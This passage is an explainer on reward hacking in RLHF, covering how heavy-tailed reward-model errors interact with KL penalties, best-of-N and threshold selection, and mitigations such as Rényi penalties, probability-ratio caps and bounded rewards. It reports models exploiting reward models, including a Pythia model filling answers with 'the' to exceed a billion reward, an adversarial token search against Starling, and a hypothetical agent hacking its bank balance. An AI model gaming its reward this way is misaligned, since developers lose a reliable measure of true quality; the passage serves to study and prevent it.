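Optimisation works much better if V and X are independent and both have light tails. The policy that maximises E[U] − β × KL multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(U/β). This factor equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β), so it acts on true value and error separately. If both are normal, the mean of each rises by its own variance divided by β. When V has four times the variance of X, four fifths of every gain in measured reward is a gain in true value. Kwa and colleagues conclude that true value grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that V has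 no upper bound.

Light tails alone aren't enough for that conclusion. Suppose V is standard normal and X is exponential with mean 1. The average of e^(X/β) is infinite when β is 1 or less, so an optimal policy exists only for β above 1. That policy raises the mean of V by 1/β, which is always less than 1, however large the KL divergence. The conclusion requires errors with a lighter tail than the exponential, such as normal errors.

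### Choosing only answers that score above a threshold

Kwa and colleagues also study a simpler kind of optimisation, in which the learner keeps only answers whose measured reward exceeds a threshold t. Suppose that V is 0 or 10 with equal probability and that the error is independent of it. An answer worth 10 needs an error above t − 10 to pass, and an answer worth 0 needs an error above t. Among the answers that pass, the odds in favour of the good ones are therefore

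S(t − 10)/S(t),

where S is the survival function of the error. For a long-tailed error this ratio approaches 1, and the selection stops distinguishing good answers from bad ones. The table gives the average true value of the answers that pass. Without selection it is 5.

| Threshold | Pareto error, m = 1, α = 2 | Exponential error, mean 10 | Normal error, standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
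| 20 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 7.3 | almost 10 |
| 1,000 | 5.05 | 7.3 | almost 10 |

Moderate selection helps with the Pareto error, but stricter selection gradually removes the benefit.

The theorem also covers true values with no upper limit, but it then needs stronger assumptions than a long-tailed error. A total above t might come from a fairly large V and a fairly large X together, which would raise the average of V. Kwa and colleagues therefore assume that the error is subexponential, so that an extreme total almost always comes from one very large term. They also require the tail of V to be lighter than that of X by a factor that grows faster than t, so that the very large term is almost always the error. The average true value then returns to what it was without selection.

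Developers often use best-of-N, a method that draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that this method leads to the same three outcomes when the true value is bounded and the error is independent of it. As N grows, the true value of the chosen answer approaches its maximum if the errors are normal, levels off if their tails are exponential, and returns to its starting point if they are heavy-tailed.

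The true value can start to fall too late for an experiment to show it. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, the true value peaked and then fell within 512 candidates when the errors followed Student's t with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A developer who sees steady improvement up to some number of candidates therefore can't conclude that a larger number is safe.

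### Measuring the tails of reward models

To find out whether real rewards are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They could observe only U, since nobody can measure V and X separately. A light-tailed U suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it.

| Reward model | Texts scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
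| OpenAssistant | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | close to normal |
| Starling | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | ambiguous |
| Starling | 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, written by Llama 2 7B-chat | close to normal, with a longer tail of low scores |

For the texts written by Llama, the Hill estimate never settled across a range of thresholds, so there was no sign of a power law. For Starling's scores of random tokens, it stayed near 0.20, which would mean an α of about 5 if the tail were a power law. Random tokens are a poor stand-in for a language model's answers, so the Llama texts are the more relevant test.

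A sample of 16,000 texts contains no information about answers as rare as those in the worked example, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring texts with an attack algorithm that repeatedly replaces tokens to raise the score. After 1,000 rounds, the best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts. The probability of Llama writing that text is about e^(−1,340). A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in expected reward. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead restrict itself to the top-scoring one in 600,000 of Llama's ordinary answers.

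This is decent evidence that an ordinary KL penalty would not have failed catastrophically for Starling. It can't rule out an extreme score on some untested text, because there are more than 10^2000 possible texts. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) also notes that the measurement pools different inputs, so it doesn't give the tail for a single prompt.

For one newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the shape of the upper tail of the scores depends on where the answers come from. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) used it to score a small model's answers to competition mathematics problems. In all nine additional cases it checked, the top 20% of scores fitted a normal curve. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained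 a language model to attack the same reward model with strings of tokens that needn't mean anything. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than a normal distribution's. This doesn't establish a heavy tail in the strict sense, but it shows that the scores of ordinary answers can be a poor guide to the scores a learner will find when it searches for high ones.

### Would training find such a policy?

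A language model with a maximum answer length has a finite number of possible answers, so its reward has a maximum, as does the number of deaths in an epidemic. Kwa and colleagues still count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it can take large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist. Training may not find them, because reinforcement learning usually has to sample an answer before it can make that answer more likely. If the extreme answers have a total probability of 10^(−12), a training run with ten million samples has about a one in 100,000 chance of producing any of them. The researchers think the KL divergence is more likely to grow during training than to vanish, in which case the true value might also rise.

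Training can find extreme rewards more easily if there is a gradual path to them. In another experiment, Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B with a reward model's score as the true value, and added an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the penalty during training to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5. At first, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" slightly too often. Later, its answers consisted largely of that word, and the measured reward passed one billion. The experiment shows that standard training can follow a gradual path to extreme rewards, but the researchers designed the error to provide one. They note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the failure.

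They also worry about the common practice of holding the KL divergence near a target. In their toy model, a learner can change the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme the exploits are. When the measured reward is already large, the learner gains most from more extreme exploits, and it can stay near the KL target by letting ordinary quality slip. This explanation is plausible, but they don't claim to have proved it.

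Future rewards may have heavier tails than the scores given to today's chatbot answers. The researchers' post gives the example of an agent trained to maximise its expected wealth, which might try to hack its bank account to show an astronomical balance even if the chance of success were tiny. In physics simulations, learners have exploited bugs to reach values thousands of times larger than normal. A human or AI judge with an unbounded scale could be persuaded to give an enormous score.

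### Errors that depend on the true value

The reassuring results for light tails assume that error and true value are independent, but this is probably false. Kwa and colleagues note that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found earlier that optimising hard against small reward models lowers the true value. Independent errors can't explain this if rewards are light-tailed, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that high-error answers also tend to have low value.

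Kwa and colleagues give an example of how dependence can break the guarantee. Suppose the true value V is standard normal, and the error is normal with standard deviation 2 if V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The reward model can then badly overrate only mediocre answers, so they fill the top scores. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true value goes to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually approaches 1, because the best of the mediocre answers need the smallest errors to pass the threshold. With independent errors, it would grow without limit.

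Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the same effect for questions with a definite answer. Suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers are both normal. Right answers score higher on average, by an amount d, but the standard deviation of wrong answers is larger by s. Best-of-N helps at first, but the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

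N = e^(d²/(2s²)).

With d = 1, this is about 7 candidates for s = 0.5 and about 3,000 for s = 0.25. As the number of candidates grows beyond that point, the chance of choosing a right answer approaches zero, even though all the tails are normal.

Fat-tailed errors can also do more harm when they depend on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give an example of the strong form in which the true value is exponential with mean 1 and low-value answers tend to have larger errors. Overall, the errors follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α and scale m, and the average true value of answers that score above t falls like t^(−α).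 With α = 2 and m = 1, answers that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. The average falls faster when the tail is thinner (larger α), so α alone doesn't determine how much harm optimisation does.

Real reward models sometimes fail in this way. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five kinds of task, with 32 candidate answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score were at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming. One test there used a Starling model of the same size as the one Kwa and colleagues had examined. Choosing the program it scored highest out of 32 gave a share of correct programs 16.5 percentage points lower than choosing at random. A tail that looks light therefore doesn't guarantee that high scores mean good answers.

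### Penalties that notice large changes in probability

A developer can replace the KL penalty with one that reacts more strongly when an answer becomes much more likely. Zhang and colleagues use the Rényi divergence of order r,

1/(r − 1) × ln E₀[(π(y)/π₀(y))^r],

where E₀ averages over the original model's answers. It approaches the KL divergence as r approaches 1. Order 2 is equivalent to a chi-squared penalty, which *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposed for training on human preferences. As r goes to infinity, only the largest ratio between new and old probabilities matters.

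The table shows these penalties for the policy that gained 200. The last column shows the Pareto rewards for which a fixed budget for each penalty limits the expected reward.

| Penalty | Cost of the policy | Controls Pareto rewards with |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.0017 | no α |
| Rényi, order 2 | 9.2 | α above 2 |
| Rényi, order 3 | 13.8 | α above 1.5 |
| Largest probability ratio (infinite order) | 18.4 | α above 1 |

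The last column follows from Hölder's inequality, which gives a limit whenever the reward has a finite moment of order r/(r − 1). Zhang and colleagues' own guarantee applies only to rewards with tails no heavier than a stretched Weibull's, which excludes lognormal and fat-tailed rewards.

Zhang and colleagues compared the KL penalty with Rényi penalties by training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model, whose scores they raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power to create heavy tails. A stronger reward model stood in for the true value. Under the KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed during training. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they generally rose and levelled off. The comparison somewhat favours the Rényi penalties because it used the same β throughout and a higher order never gives a smaller divergence, so some of the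 benefit may come simply from a stronger penalty.

The simplest option is to cap the probability ratio directly. If no answer may become more than 1,000 times as likely as before, the expected reward in the Pareto example can't exceed 63, the average of the original model's top 0.1% of rewards. The expected harm also can't exceed 1,000 times the original model's, whatever errors the reward contains. The researchers' post compares this with quantilizers, a method Jessica Taylor developed in 2016. The guarantee is weak if the original model's expected harm is already high, and a tight cap keeps the learner from often giving excellent answers that the original model rarely gave.

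Best-of-N has such a cap built in, because it can't make any answer more than N times as likely. With N = 1,000, rewards that originally had a probability of 10^(−12) still have a probability below one in a billion. This prevents the runaway rewards of the KL example, though the selected answers may still be no better than random ones.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust how cautiously they optimise the reward for each prompt, using a Hill estimate to move between a KL-style and a chi-squared-style rule. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But they assume bounded rewards and use "heavy-tailed" to mean that many answers score close to the maximum, so they don't test Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

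The KL penalty can still be useful. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), training against an ordinary reward model worked much better with the penalty than without it. The paper's alternative, retraining the reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, made the penalty unnecessary.

### Bounding the reward

The developer can also remove the tail by bounding the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares each answer's score with the scores of reference answers and passes the difference through the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which lies between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 5 points above the reference gets 0.993, and one that scores a million points above gets almost exactly 1. With this bound, a KL divergence of 0.0017 can raise the expected reward by at most 0.03.

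The bound has to apply to each answer's reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding the average achieves nothing, because a policy can push the average to an extreme level with almost no KL divergence and then gains nothing by improving its ordinary answers.

Bounding the reward is a poor choice when the true value itself has a heavy tail, as a trading agent's profits do. It replaces the reward model's error with a new one, because the bounded reward no longer reflects the size of the largest losses.

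Bounding the reward with a function that preserves the order of the scores also doesn't change which answer best-of-N selects, because best-of-N depends only on that order. The developer has to limit N instead. Gui and colleagues used half of the prompts, with known correct answers, to choose a limit in each case where the top-scoring answers were worse than average, then measured the effect on the other half. In the six bad cases for programming, this raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with always choosing the best of 32.
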